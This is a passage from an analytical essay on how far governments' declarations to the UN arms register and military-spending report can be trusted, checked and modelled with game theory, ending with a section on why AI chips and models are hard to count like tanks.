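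Fear also does not explain some of the reports that governments send. Vietnam, which has a serious maritime dispute with China, submitted reports for 23 of the 31 years from 1992 to 2022, although 16 of them were nil reports. India reported its transfers for 2019, while Pakistan, once a regular participant, did not.

Rivalry may do more damage by making each state's willingness to report depend on whether others do. A government might be willing to reveal its imports only if its neighbours reveal theirs. If one neighbour stops, perhaps only because an official has changed jobs, the government gets less in return for reporting and has less reason to continue. A few accidental gaps could then lead a whole region to stop. South East Asia's record is consistent with this but does not prove it. Singapore was an exception, and kept reporting for years when none of its neighbours did.

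### Silent at the UN, open at home

A government's failure to report its military spending to the UN is usually weak evidence of secrecy. SIPRI tried to estimate the 2019 spending of 168 states, and Wezeman and Wezeman report that 147 of them had published their military budgets in official sources. Only 43 states filed the UN report for that year, so at least 104 published a budget at home without sending the figures to the UN, or roughly five out of six of those that did not report. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* describes a workshop in April 2026 at which SIPRI's experts showed officials how to turn such budgets into UN reports.

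A published budget may be incomplete, as China's is, and foreigners may struggle to find or read it. But a government that wanted to hide its total spending would be unlikely to publish it in its own budget. The 21 states that published nothing at home deserve more suspicion, because they gave the UN no figure either.

Arms purchases are harder to judge this way because nobody has made a similar count of how many governments publish their weapons deliveries at home. The United States names the weapons it plans to buy in its budget documents, so little information about its own forces is lost when it does not report. When Algeria or Egypt does not report, much less official information is available.

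## Checking declared weapons against other evidence

When a government does report, its neighbours still need to know whether its figures are right. The Vienna Document gave states in Europe the right to send inspectors, but the Register does not, so neighbours have to rely on other evidence. They can compare the seller's report with the buyer's, search public sources for deliveries that nobody declared, or compare a state's declared holdings with an outside inventory such as *The Military Balance*. All these checks turn up large gaps, but most have several possible explanations.

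### The seller's figure and the buyer's

For 2019, exporters reported sending 445 armoured combat vehicles to 11 states that also reported to the Register. Importers reported receiving 100 from five exporters that also reported. The two totals should be about equal, because both cover only deals between states that both filed reports. Wezeman and Wezeman, who made the comparison, had already left out vehicles marked as non-military.

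The reports for 2017 were no more consistent. In *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, Wezeman (2019) compared them entry by entry. Exporters filed 306 entries, but Wezeman could check only 81 against the buyer's report, because most of the others concerned buyers that had not reported or items outside the Register's categories. Only 20 of the 81 matched, even though Wezeman counted differences of up to 25% as matches. Exporters named 33 buyers that also filed reports, and 15 of them reported no imports.

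Differences over definitions and delivery dates explain some of these gaps, and leases explain others. The United States still owns the weapons it leases out, so it does not count them as transfers, but the borrower often reports an import. Wezeman found in 2003 that, because of this practice, the United States had omitted most of the warships it transferred abroad from its early reports.

Governments also declare things that add nothing to the buyer's armed forces. About a quarter of the entries for 2017 were for items such as museum pieces and weapons on loan for a demonstration. Slovakia declared armoured vehicles it sent to Egypt and Czechia, though they had apparently been in Slovakia only for repair.

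Some items reported as weapons are not weapons. In the reports that the United Nations (2020) published for 2019, Bulgaria lists 100 large-calibre artillery systems exported to Algeria. The description column shows that they were smoke dischargers, tubes that fire smoke grenades to hide a vehicle from view. A Moroccan official who read only the number would have thought that Algeria had bought 100 guns. Bulgaria also lists 100 of the same dischargers as artillery imported from Ukraine. If Ukraine's officials correctly left them out of their own report, anyone comparing the two countries' numbers would think that 100 guns were missing from Ukraine's.

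Mistakes like these are easy to make because the foreign ministry often files the report using figures from customs or the defence ministry. They could account for much of the gap of 345 vehicles in 2019. Only 11 buyers were involved, so a single buyer could have caused most of the gap by missing one large order or counting it in a different year.

Comparing exporters' and importers' reports can also reveal a figure that one side withheld. Australia entered the number of missiles and launchers it imported from the United States in 2017 as "Not declared", but the American report gave the number as four. Wezeman suggests that an exporter and an importer may sometimes agree to leave a deal out, in which case comparing their reports would not reveal it.

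Exporters' and importers' declarations can agree closely when totalled over several years, which avoids most of the confusion over dates. According to Defense News' *German documents reveal Singapore received more Leopard 2 tanks* (2019), Germany declared exporting 161 Leopard 2 tanks to Singapore between 2007 and 2012, and Singapore declared receiving 156. The totals differ by only 3%, and both are far above the 96 tanks that Singapore had announced in 2006. For a neighbour such as Malaysia, the extra 60 or so tanks mattered much more than the discrepancy of five.

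### Deliveries that neither side declared

Public sources can reveal deals that neither the exporter nor the importer reported, such as the two dozen or so Russian combat aircraft and attack helicopters that Egypt received in 2019. Wezeman and Wezeman also found that, in the same year, Germany delivered an estimated 24 armoured combat vehicles to Austria and China delivered two combat aircraft to Myanmar, none of which appeared in any report to the Register.

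The German omission is probably innocent. Germany usually describes its exports in detail and had little reason to hide a sale to Austria, a friendly neighbour. An official may have missed the vehicles or decided they did not meet the definition.

The Russian omission looks deliberate, since a fighter is clearly a combat aircraft. Russia had also left out up to 15 MiG-29M fighters and up to 15 Ka-52 attack helicopters that it delivered to Egypt in 2017, and officials are unlikely to overlook the same customer repeatedly. But Russia wasn't keeping the sales secret, since the manufacturer, Russian media and the president's office had all mentioned the 2017 deliveries. Egypt objects to the Register, and Russia may leave out its sales to Egypt as a favour, though this is only a guess.

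A large omission isn't necessarily more suspicious than a small one. The United States included the first 18 of 36 Apache attack helicopters for South Korea in its report for 2016, but left the other 18 out of its report for 2017. It also left out three for Indonesia. American officials had spoken openly about both deliveries, so the omissions could not have hidden them. Russia and Belarus both failed to declare at least four T-72B3 tanks that Russia delivered in 2017, although that delivery had also been announced.

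A report may also be late, or available somewhere else. OSCE governments send one another copies of their reports on arms transfers, so a researcher who cannot find a report at the UN may find it among the OSCE's documents. *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2025), from the United States Mission to the OSCE, is the American report for 2023 and lists 30 M1A1 tanks exported to Poland. The mission circulated it in February 2025, more than eight months after the UN's deadline. Anyone who searched the OSCE's documents a month earlier could have wrongly concluded that the United States had not declared the tanks.

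### How SIPRI counts deliveries

SIPRI can find undeclared deliveries because it builds its database from public sources, including newspapers, trade magazines, company announcements, budget documents and blogs. According to a chapter in *Arms, Transparency and Security in South-East Asia* (Gill and Mak, 1997), SIPRI's researchers worked through about 200 publications at the time. They generally wanted at least three sources for a deal, or at least a few that agreed if the sources conflicted badly.

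Thailand's search for a light combat aircraft shows why researchers needed several sources. In November 1991 one magazine reported that the Thai air force had chosen 38 AMX attack aircraft and could sign a contract within a month. Three months later, another reported that the AMX was still competing with the British Hawk. By April 1992 several magazines were reporting an order for 36 Czechoslovak L-39s, though one put the number at 26. Thailand received 36 L-39s, but a book published in 1995 still listed an order for 38 AMXs.

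Three sources may amount to only one if they all repeat the same official or copy one another. Trade magazines often do not say where they got a figure, so SIPRI cannot always tell whether its sources are independent. Its researchers also have to estimate what the sources leave out. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* explains that the database puts uncertain numbers and dates in brackets.

The estimates are better for some weapons than for others. Ships are hard to hide and usually have a number painted on the hull, and enthusiasts follow aircraft closely. Towed guns and missiles get much less attention. When SIPRI compared its figures for 1992 with the Register, it found that it had counted only a third as many armoured vehicles and artillery pieces as governments had declared, so a declared delivery that is missing from SIPRI's database is no reason for suspicion.

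SIPRI often estimated missile numbers by assuming that a ship or aircraft came with the weapons reference books listed for it. Such an estimate cannot show whether a government has declared the right number of missiles.

SIPRI's totals would differ from the Register's even if both were perfect, because the two count different things. SIPRI sets a lower minimum size for most ships (100 tonnes) and a higher one for artillery (100 mm). It also includes ground-to-air missile systems, many radars and leases of at least three months. Anyone checking a declaration therefore has to compare individual deals instead of totals.

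Even when SIPRI and a government agree on a deal, SIPRI may have taken its figure from the government. The Register is one of its most frequently used sources. In its report for 2017, for example, France listed more than 600 armoured combat vehicles exported to nine countries, including some numbers that nobody had published before. If SIPRI then entered those numbers in its database, a reader who later found that the two matched would only be comparing France's figures with themselves. (For military spending, SIPRI generally treats national figures as accurate until it has convincing evidence against them.)

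SIPRI's figures for secretive exporters are probably more independent, but they are also less certain. The World Peace Foundation's *SIPRI's arms trade data for 2017* notes that there is no official data on China's exports outside the Register and very little on Russia's. For those countries, SIPRI has to rely more on press reports, which may be based on only a rumour or a single photograph.

### Declared holdings and outside inventories

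SIPRI's database covers deliveries, so a reader who wants to check a state's holdings usually turns to IISS. In the preface to an earlier edition of *The Military Balance*, IISS describes the figures as its own assessments, based on a wide variety of sources. It also mentions the cooperation of the governments covered, so some figures may come from the same ministries that report to the Register. IISS warns against comparing editions carelessly, because a figure can change without any change in the armed forces.

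An inventory can set limits on what a truthful government could have imported. Turkey, which declared 966 imported tanks in the early 1990s, had 497 more tanks in 1996 than in 1991 by IISS's estimate. It was not building tanks of its own, so if IISS was right it must have imported at least that many. If it had declared only 400, IISS's figures would have exposed the declaration as too low. But it could have hidden almost half of its imports by declaring 500, and the figures would still have been consistent:

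500 imported − 3 scrapped = 497 more tanks

Greece could have hidden all 897 of its imported tanks from a check against IISS's inventory estimates, because the estimate of its tank force fell over the same period. An inventory is therefore a weak check on imports when an army scraps old weapons as it receives new ones.

Comparing one stock with another should be simpler, once the reader has checked that both figures cover the same types of weapon. Argentina declared 385 battle tanks for 2019. Of these, 231 were Argentine-built TAMs, which weigh about 30 tonnes. The rest were lighter vehicles, 115 Austrian SK-105s and 39 French AMX-13s. IISS lists light tanks separately, so only the 231 TAMs are comparable with its figure for main battle tanks. A reader who used 385 would think that Argentina had exaggerated its tank force by two thirds. The AMX-13, at about 15 tonnes, is also too light for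 the Register's own battle tank category.

Argentina's aircraft are harder to compare. It declared 76 combat aircraft, but described only 16 of them, all Super-Étendard jets, as attack aircraft. Another 18 were for maritime patrol and hunting submarines, ten were trainers, and 32, including Cessna business jets, were for transport and other general work. Depending on how many of the patrol aircraft and trainers could carry weapons, an outside analyst might count from 16 to 44 combat aircraft. Argentina was clearly not hiding anything, since it described what the aircraft were for. If it had sent only the total, a neighbour could have thought its air force was much stronger than it was.

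Governments are least able to make this check where they would most like to. IISS's *The Military Balance 2024* (2024) estimates that Russia had lost over 2,900 main battle tanks in Ukraine, about as many as it had in active service when the full-scale war began. Russia had left its holdings out of its report for 2019, so other governments had no official figure from that report to compare with the estimate.

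### What a mismatch proves

If two governments report different numbers for the same deal, at least one has made a mistake, withheld something or followed a different rule. The numbers alone do not show which government it was, or why.

Other details can help explain why two governments' reports disagree. Differences in definition often become clear once both governments name the weapon model. The evidence that a report is wrong is stronger when it conflicts with the same government's public statements, as Wezeman and colleagues found in several cases, because the other government's records can't explain that conflict. A simple mistake is unlikely when a government repeatedly omits the same customer, as Russia did with Egypt.

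A deliberate omission shows that a government was willing to give an incomplete account, which gives its neighbours a reason to check its other figures more carefully. It does not show that the weapons are for an attack, and it breaks no law, since reporting to the Register is voluntary.

Matching reports can also be wrong. In September 2008 Somali pirates seized the *Faina*, a ship carrying 33 Ukrainian T-72 tanks. The Kenyan government said the tanks were its own, but leaked American diplomatic cables later described them as bound for southern Sudan. If Ukraine had declared exporting 33 tanks to Kenya, and Kenya had declared importing them, the two reports would have matched but been wrong about who was getting the tanks.

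### What governments have done about mismatches

The Register has no procedure for dealing with mismatches. In 2003 Wezeman noted that the UN office running it could ask a government only about obvious errors, such as a weapon in the wrong category. Some of those errors still get through, as Bulgaria's smoke dischargers did, because the UN publishes reports "as received". Gill and Mak also point out that the Register has no forum where governments can discuss one another's figures. Expert groups review the categories and procedures but do not investigate individual reports. The early warning UNODA hopes for therefore depends on governments themselves acting on the reports.

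Governments may ask one another about mismatches in private, so the lack of public cases does not prove that they never ask. The UN issued 27 corrections to 15 of the Register's first 27 annual reports. Some probably fixed misprints, and it is unclear whether any followed a question from another government. The last corrections were to the report covering 2011. Since then, almost all governments have moved to an online form, which may let them fix errors without a printed notice.

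The best-known diplomatic dispute over a report began in 1996, when China protested because the United States had reported arms deliveries to Taiwan. The report's accuracy was not at issue. The next year the United States called the buyer "the Chinese province of Taiwan", but China had already stopped reporting and did not resume for about a decade. Wezeman was not sure that Taiwan was the only reason. If it was the main one, the Register lost a major exporter's reports because another government had honestly reported its own sales.

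Journalists sometimes ask questions that governments do not ask in public. German export documents listed seven more Leopard 2 tanks for Singapore in 2016 and another 18 in 2017. When Defense News asked about the 2017 delivery, officials pointed to an earlier statement that Singapore had acquired no other variants of the tank, which left open whether it had bought more of the same variant. The manufacturer declined to comment.

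Researchers have made the most visible use of the reports. Half of the exporters' entries for 2017 concerned buyers that had not filed their own reports, and many of these entries gave more exact numbers than any other public source. Public cases in which a mismatch in the Register led to a sanctions inquiry are hard to find. The Security Council's 2010 arms embargo on Iran used the Register's categories but did not rely on declared figures.

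Russia objects even to that limited use. The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025) records that on 24 October 2025 Russia's delegate cited arms embargoes as a reason to be sceptical about widening the Register. Russia had voted for the 2010 resolution, but it had also been one of Iran's main arms suppliers. Russia's complaint concerns the categories, but a government could reasonably worry more about investigators using its reports as evidence. An exporter that expected this would have a strong reason to leave out its most questionable sales.

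## When an unverified declaration should be believed

Outside checks cover only part of what governments declare, so a neighbouring government often has little evidence beyond the declared number. How much it should believe that number depends on what the declaring government would have reported if its actual holdings had been different. Economists and political scientists study this problem with simple game-theory models in which each side knows the other's interests but not its secrets.

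### When a declaration costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that costs the same to send whether or not it is true. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is secretly arming, and the rival then declares a low number of weapons. If the rival isn't arming, it declares "low" because that is true. If it is arming, it declares "low" because it doesn't want its neighbour to react. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the chance that the rival is arming after it has declared "low":

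(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The 1s are the chances that an arming state and a peaceful state would each declare "low". Because they are equal, the declaration leaves the estimate at 30%. Game theorists call this outcome "babbling". According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, every cheap-talk game has such an outcome, and it is the only outcome if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is.

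Rivals' interests usually overlap a little. A state may want its neighbour to underestimate its missiles, but not by so much that the neighbour ends up in a war by mistake. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender in this position can in effect report only a range, and that its messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. The theorem still holds after Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in its proof.

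Suppose a state has between 0 and 1,000 missiles, and its neighbour considers every number equally likely. The neighbour wants to prepare for the true number, while the state wants it to prepare for 100 fewer. The neighbour can believe at most two messages, "under 700" and "over 700", and it prepares for the average of the stated range, either 350 or 850. A state with exactly 700 missiles wants its neighbour to prepare for 600, which is 250 away from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A state with any other number does better by sending the true message.

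If the state wanted its neighbour to prepare for only 50 fewer missiles than it had, the neighbour could believe a declaration that placed the total in one of three ranges, divided at about 533 and 867. If the state wanted its neighbour to prepare for at least 250 too few, the neighbour could believe nothing it declared. States are asked to report exact numbers to the Register, but a reader with no other evidence should take a declaration of 312 missiles to mean "fairly few" at best.

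Neighbours usually have more reason to believe a high declared figure than a low one, because a government that declares a large build-up risks provoking them. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can respond by finding new allies, building arms or striking first, and finds that an adversary's words alone can then affect perceptions of its intentions. A high figure is less convincing from a government that wants to look strong, either to deter an attack or, like some NATO members now, to meet a spending target.

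### Adding a chance of exposure

A false declaration is not quite free if someone might expose it. Suppose deceit gains a state 4 if nobody detects it and costs 10 if somebody does, while honesty yields 0. If p is the chance of detection, deceit yields on average

4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 4 − 14p

This is positive only when p is below 4/14, or about 29%. Above that level, an arming state does better to tell the truth, stop arming or file no report, so its neighbour can believe a declaration of "low". Outside evidence can therefore deter lies even if it would miss most of them.

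Deceit is worthwhile for a state while the chance of detection, p, is below G / (G + C), where G is the gain from undetected deceit and C is the loss from exposure. A false entry in the Register breaks no law, and governments seldom challenge one another's figures in public, so C may be small. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 1 instead of 10, deceit is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 80%. The threshold is also 80% if the loss is 10 but the state hopes to gain 40 from a surprise attack. A government planning an invasion, as Russia was in early 2022, has little reason to fear embarrassment over a false figure, so declarations are least reliable when neighbours have the most to fear.

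Honest governments may also be treated as cheats, because their figures may fail to match for innocent reasons. If the chance of this is 10%, honesty yields −1 on average, and lying is worse than honesty only if the chance of detecting it exceeds 5/14, or 36%. Vague category definitions make innocent mismatches more likely, so they make deceit more attractive as well as harder to prove.

A neighbour rarely knows what its rival would gain from lying or lose from exposure. If it thinks the risk of exposure would stop half of arming states from declaring "low", such a declaration should reduce its estimate of the chance that the rival is arming from 30% to about 18% (0.15 / 0.85). That might justify delaying an arms purchase, but not cancelling it.

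### Shared interests, voters and old reports

Unverified declarations can help two governments that would both rather not arm. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two governments that almost certainly prefer that neither side arms, though each would arm if it expected the other to. Each also has a small chance of wanting to arm whatever the other does. Without talks, this small chance is enough to make an arms race certain. The most nervous governments arm as a precaution, which gives slightly calmer governments a reason to arm, and so on until all of them do. If the two governments can first exchange messages that are neither verified nor binding ("cheap talk"), an arms race can become very unlikely.

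This result holds only if the chance that a government is determined to arm is small enough, and 30% is far from small. Unverified declarations can calm two governments when each mainly fears that the other will arm out of fear. Providing that reassurance is the first purpose the General Assembly gave the Register. Declarations do much less to reassure a government that has good reason to suspect its neighbour.

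A government that publishes a false declaration also misleads its own parliament, auditors and newspapers, and a minister caught doing so may have to resign. This risk is much greater in Norway than in Russia, so the same declaration deserves more belief when it comes from Norway. The risk also depends on whether anyone at home reads the report. An essay from SIPRI describes how Brazil spent years openly debating its purchases of submarines and combat aircraft before deciding on them in 2009 and 2013, and how Ghana's parliament regularly discusses details of military spending. A false report to the UN could contradict what such legislators already know. Where parliament knows less, members may find the report itself useful, because they can ask why the government told the UN about weapons it had not mentioned to them.

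Filing every year makes a lie harder to maintain. If a state has to repeat the lie for five years, and the chance of detection is 7% each year, the chance that someone detects it at least once is

1 − 0.93^5 = 30%

which is just above the 29% threshold. But this assumes that each year brings an independent chance of detection, and a factory that satellites missed last year is likely to escape them this year too. The state may also have gained what it wanted before anyone finds out. Old reports still give investigators something to work with, because a defector or a new government can contradict them many years later.

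### Acts that cost an aggressor more

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would find more costly than a state without them would. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways leaders can send one. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon finds it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

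Unlike Fearon's leaders, who want others to believe their threats, a government that declares few weapons wants others to believe it is harmless. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose a peaceful state loses 2 by withdrawing tanks from a border, a state planning an attack loses 8, and either gains 5 if its neighbour is reassured. Withdrawing would leave the peaceful state 3 better off and the other 3 worse off, so only the peaceful state does it.

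In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Withdrawing the divisions made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder, and Western governments could watch them leave, whereas an official could easily have written a lower tank total on a form.

Reporting takes some staff time every year. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) uses the term "installment costs" for costs that a state commits itself to paying in future, such as the upkeep of an American nuclear base in Europe, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year. In Quek's experiments, signals with low installment costs were no more credible than free ones, and only high costs made them more credible. The same was true of sunk costs and tied hands. A form that takes a few officials a few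 weeks costs very little by comparison, and it costs honest and dishonest governments about the same.

The exception in the experiments was "reducible costs", Quek's term for costs that a sender pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. These made a signal more credible even when they were low. A deposit that a government forfeits if inspectors find its declaration false would work similarly, but none of the arms reporting systems requires one.

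Joining a treaty may constrain a government more than filing a voluntary report. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes commitments and costly signals as two of the main ways international institutions might influence states. A treaty party that submits no report breaks its commitment, but this matters little if nobody reacts, as happened under the Inter-American Convention.

### When silence looks guilty

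If governments could prove their figures, readers could learn a good deal when a government withheld them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of theory to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who in 1981 studied people who can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

Imagine five states with 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 missiles. Each can prove its number, and each wants its neighbours to think it has few. If all five stay silent, neighbours assume each has the average, 300. The states with 100 and 200 therefore gain by proving their numbers. The average among the silent states is now 400, so the state with 300 also proves its number. That raises the average to 450, so the state with 400 proves its number too. Only the state with 500 has nothing to gain by doing so, and its neighbours can infer its number from its silence.

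This chain of disclosures never starts if the states can't prove what they report. All five can write "100" on a form, so the state that really has 100 missiles gains nothing by reporting. The Register is closer to this case than to the one Grossman and Milgrom studied, although a seller's matching report can partly confirm an import.

The argument also assumes that governments know their figures, can report them easily and have only one reason to withhold them. Most governments do not report to the Register, often because of staff changes or a lack of interest. Suppose again that a neighbour puts the chance of secret arming at 30%. If 10% of peaceful states and 40% of arming states fail to report, silence should raise that estimate to 63%. If the shares are 50% and 60%, silence should raise it only to 34%. A state that is hiding something therefore attracts less suspicion by staying silent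 when many peaceful states also fail to report.

A weak state may also keep quiet because it fears an attack and wants its neighbours to overestimate its forces. In that case, the states with the fewest missiles have the most reason to say nothing. Baliga and Sjöström find in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that a small country can refuse inspections and use the resulting uncertainty as a substitute for weapons. A stronger rival that can't tell whether the country is armed may leave it alone, so the country has less need to arm, but it runs the risk that the rival will attack anyway.

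### Openness can help an attacker

Governments could make their declarations far more credible by letting others check them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments often refuse. In its model, one state might arm and the other watches it. The first can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors, allow overflights or volunteer information. Openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also reveal where the state's weapons are, how little ammunition it has and how well it protects its leaders.

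An agreement to limit arms needs a chance of detection high enough to deter cheating, but the information revealed must not make attacking or arming more attractive than keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

The first condition extends the earlier calculation. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

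(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the agreement, which the cheat loses whether it succeeds or is caught. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were punished, and k is the cost of trying. Others have to watch a state more closely if it can arm faster. For example, if S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, a state with a 10% chance of success needs to face at least a 22% chance of detection. If its chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 63%.

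Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies could count them. Checking land and air forces would have required inspectors, which Britain did not want. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. An honest declaration of those stocks would have revealed the same weakness, even without inspectors.

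Other states can easily misread a refusal to allow inspections, as happened with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security office that hid the weapons programmes and also protected him. He had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, but this is less certain, because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam.

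Better methods of checking can ease the trade-off. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles dropped a proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections. Instead, the United States designed a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest trusted third parties, and note that better satellites let states learn more without asking for access.

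The same trade-off affected the Vienna Document's detailed lists once Russia and Ukraine were at war. Unlike the agreements in Coe and Vaynman's model, the Register sets no limits. A state that wants more tanks can buy them and report them truthfully, so it has less reason to lie than a state that has promised not to buy any.

### Few tests of the effects

There is very little evidence on whether declarations change what other governments do. In 1997 Gill and Mak wrote that researchers needed to do much more theoretical and empirical work on the link between transparency and security. Since then, no published study seems to have measured whether reports to the Register or the UN spending report changed a rival's beliefs, its arms purchases or the risk of war. In his foreword to a 2003 United Nations report, the Secretary-General credited the Register with discouraging excessive accumulations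 of arms, but this is an official's opinion rather than a measured effect.

Governments in peaceful regions report more often, so reporting states would fight fewer wars than non-reporting states even if the reports had no effect. Comparing the two groups would therefore be misleading. Direct evidence that reports changed beliefs is mostly in secret intelligence files. Historians could eventually compare a government's estimates of a rival just before and just after the rival's first report. Researchers could also study what happened when a state stopped reporting for an incidental reason, such as an official's retirement.

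In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's ideas about reassurance in a laboratory experiment and found strong support for the direction of the predicted effects. They also note that little empirical work exists on reassurance between real states. Their own evidence is indirect, because players in a laboratory don't risk an invasion. The experiment also tested costly signals, and an annual report isn't a costly signal.

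The best-documented case of a report having an effect is Ukraine's report to the Register for 2007, which listed tanks, artillery and small arms delivered to Kenya. After pirates seized the ship *Faina* in 2008, investigators concluded that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to southern Sudan. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin 2022) says that governments used Ukraine's report in confidential talks, and that Kenyans could debate the deal because the report was public. The report apparently gave the wrong final destination, but it was still useful because it put an official claim on record for others to question. This is only one case, however, and the hijacking did much to draw attention to it.

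### Habit, norms and talks

Kervers, a diplomat and member of the 1997 expert group, argues in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (1998) that a state that reports shows it is ready to discuss its arms transfers with others. On this view, the report matters mainly because of the conversations it makes possible, so supporters of declarations don't have to claim that the numbers prove anything. A neighbour can ask why last year's tank total rose by 50 without accusing anyone of lying, and officials who have answered such questions before are easier to reach in a crisis.

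Rivals may learn little from the declared number, because major weapons are hard to keep secret. But the declaration gives them a figure they can discuss freely, which they often can't do with secret intelligence without exposing their spies.

Reporting can also become a norm, which gives officials who favour openness an argument to use against colleagues who don't. If most governments report every year, a state that stops has to expect questions, and its neighbours can infer more from its silence. This effect was stronger in 2001, when participation peaked, than it is now.

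Some governments reject the idea that transparency improves security. Kervers, who recalls that experts from several countries doubted it in 1997, hoped that Europe's experience would persuade them. That experience has been a much weaker argument for transparency since 2022. According to SIPRI's essay, transparency is "merely a futile exercise in public relations" unless people can use the information to influence decisions.

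Declarations are therefore useful as an occasion for talks only if someone asks questions. Gill and Mak wanted South East Asian governments to combine any arms register with regular consultations. An official at such a meeting would have to defend a false total in front of people who might have photographs of the tanks, which would make lying riskier even though the meeting would not verify the figures.

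## Why computing power and AI models are hard to count like tanks

Officials discussing a declared tank total at least agree on what they are counting. A tank is a single object that belongs to one army, stands in one place and has little use outside war. An army with 1,000 tanks this year will probably have about as many next year. AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, are also physical objects, but they differ from tanks in most other ways. AI models, which are files of numbers, differ from tanks in all these ways.

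| | Tank | AI chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Yes | Yes, though speeds vary greatly | No, because a computer can copy it |
| One owner | Yes | Usually, but someone else may be using it | Unclear once others have copies |
| One place | Yes | Yes, but people can use it from abroad | No |
| One purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Slow change | Yes | No | No |

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

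Adding up different chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses every chip as a multiple of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on how many arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second at its peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

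Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Unlike a tank total, a total in this unit gives more weight to faster chips.

But a chip's peak speed depends on whether it stores numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers make the arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch uses the 8-bit speed. Memory and networking matter too, because a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. In Nvidia's published specifications, the ratio between the newer B300 chip and the older one is different for almost every measure.

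| Measure | H100s equal to one B300 |
|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.5 |
| 4-bit operations per second (H100 at 8 bits) | 7.5 |
| Size of memory | 3.6 |
| Speed of memory | 2.4 |
| Speed of links to other chips | 2.0 |

A state with 100,000 B300s could truthfully declare 250,000 H100-equivalents on an 8-bit measure or 750,000 on a 4-bit measure. The choice also changes comparisons between countries, because the newest American chips can do 4-bit arithmetic and Chinese ones cannot. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would add 21 times as much computing power as China in 2026 on the 8-bit measure, and 49 times as much on the 4-bit measure. IFP preferred the 8-bit figure for most purposes because leading developers still did most of their work in that format,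 but it expected 4-bit use to grow.

The H100-equivalent works worst as a unit for chips with modest processors and fast memory. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, and its rated processing power is about a sixth of the H100's. Yet IFP's *The H20 Problem* found it 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. A state with 100,000 H20s would declare about 17,000 H100-equivalents, although its chips would match 120,000 H100s at inference.

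The same problem affects trends. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A government that tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the increase in capacity to run agents.

States could avoid most of these problems by listing the number of chips of each model, so readers could apply whichever conversion they preferred. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a fuller list that would also cover memory, networking and cooling equipment. This list is modelled on the inventories of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

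Even a perfect list would soon be out of date. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a state's stock grew that fast and the state followed the Register's timetable, it would report its 31 December stock by 31 May, when the actual stock would already be nearly 50% larger. Just before the next report was due a year later, the stock would be about 3.7 times the declared figure.

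### Who holds a rented chip

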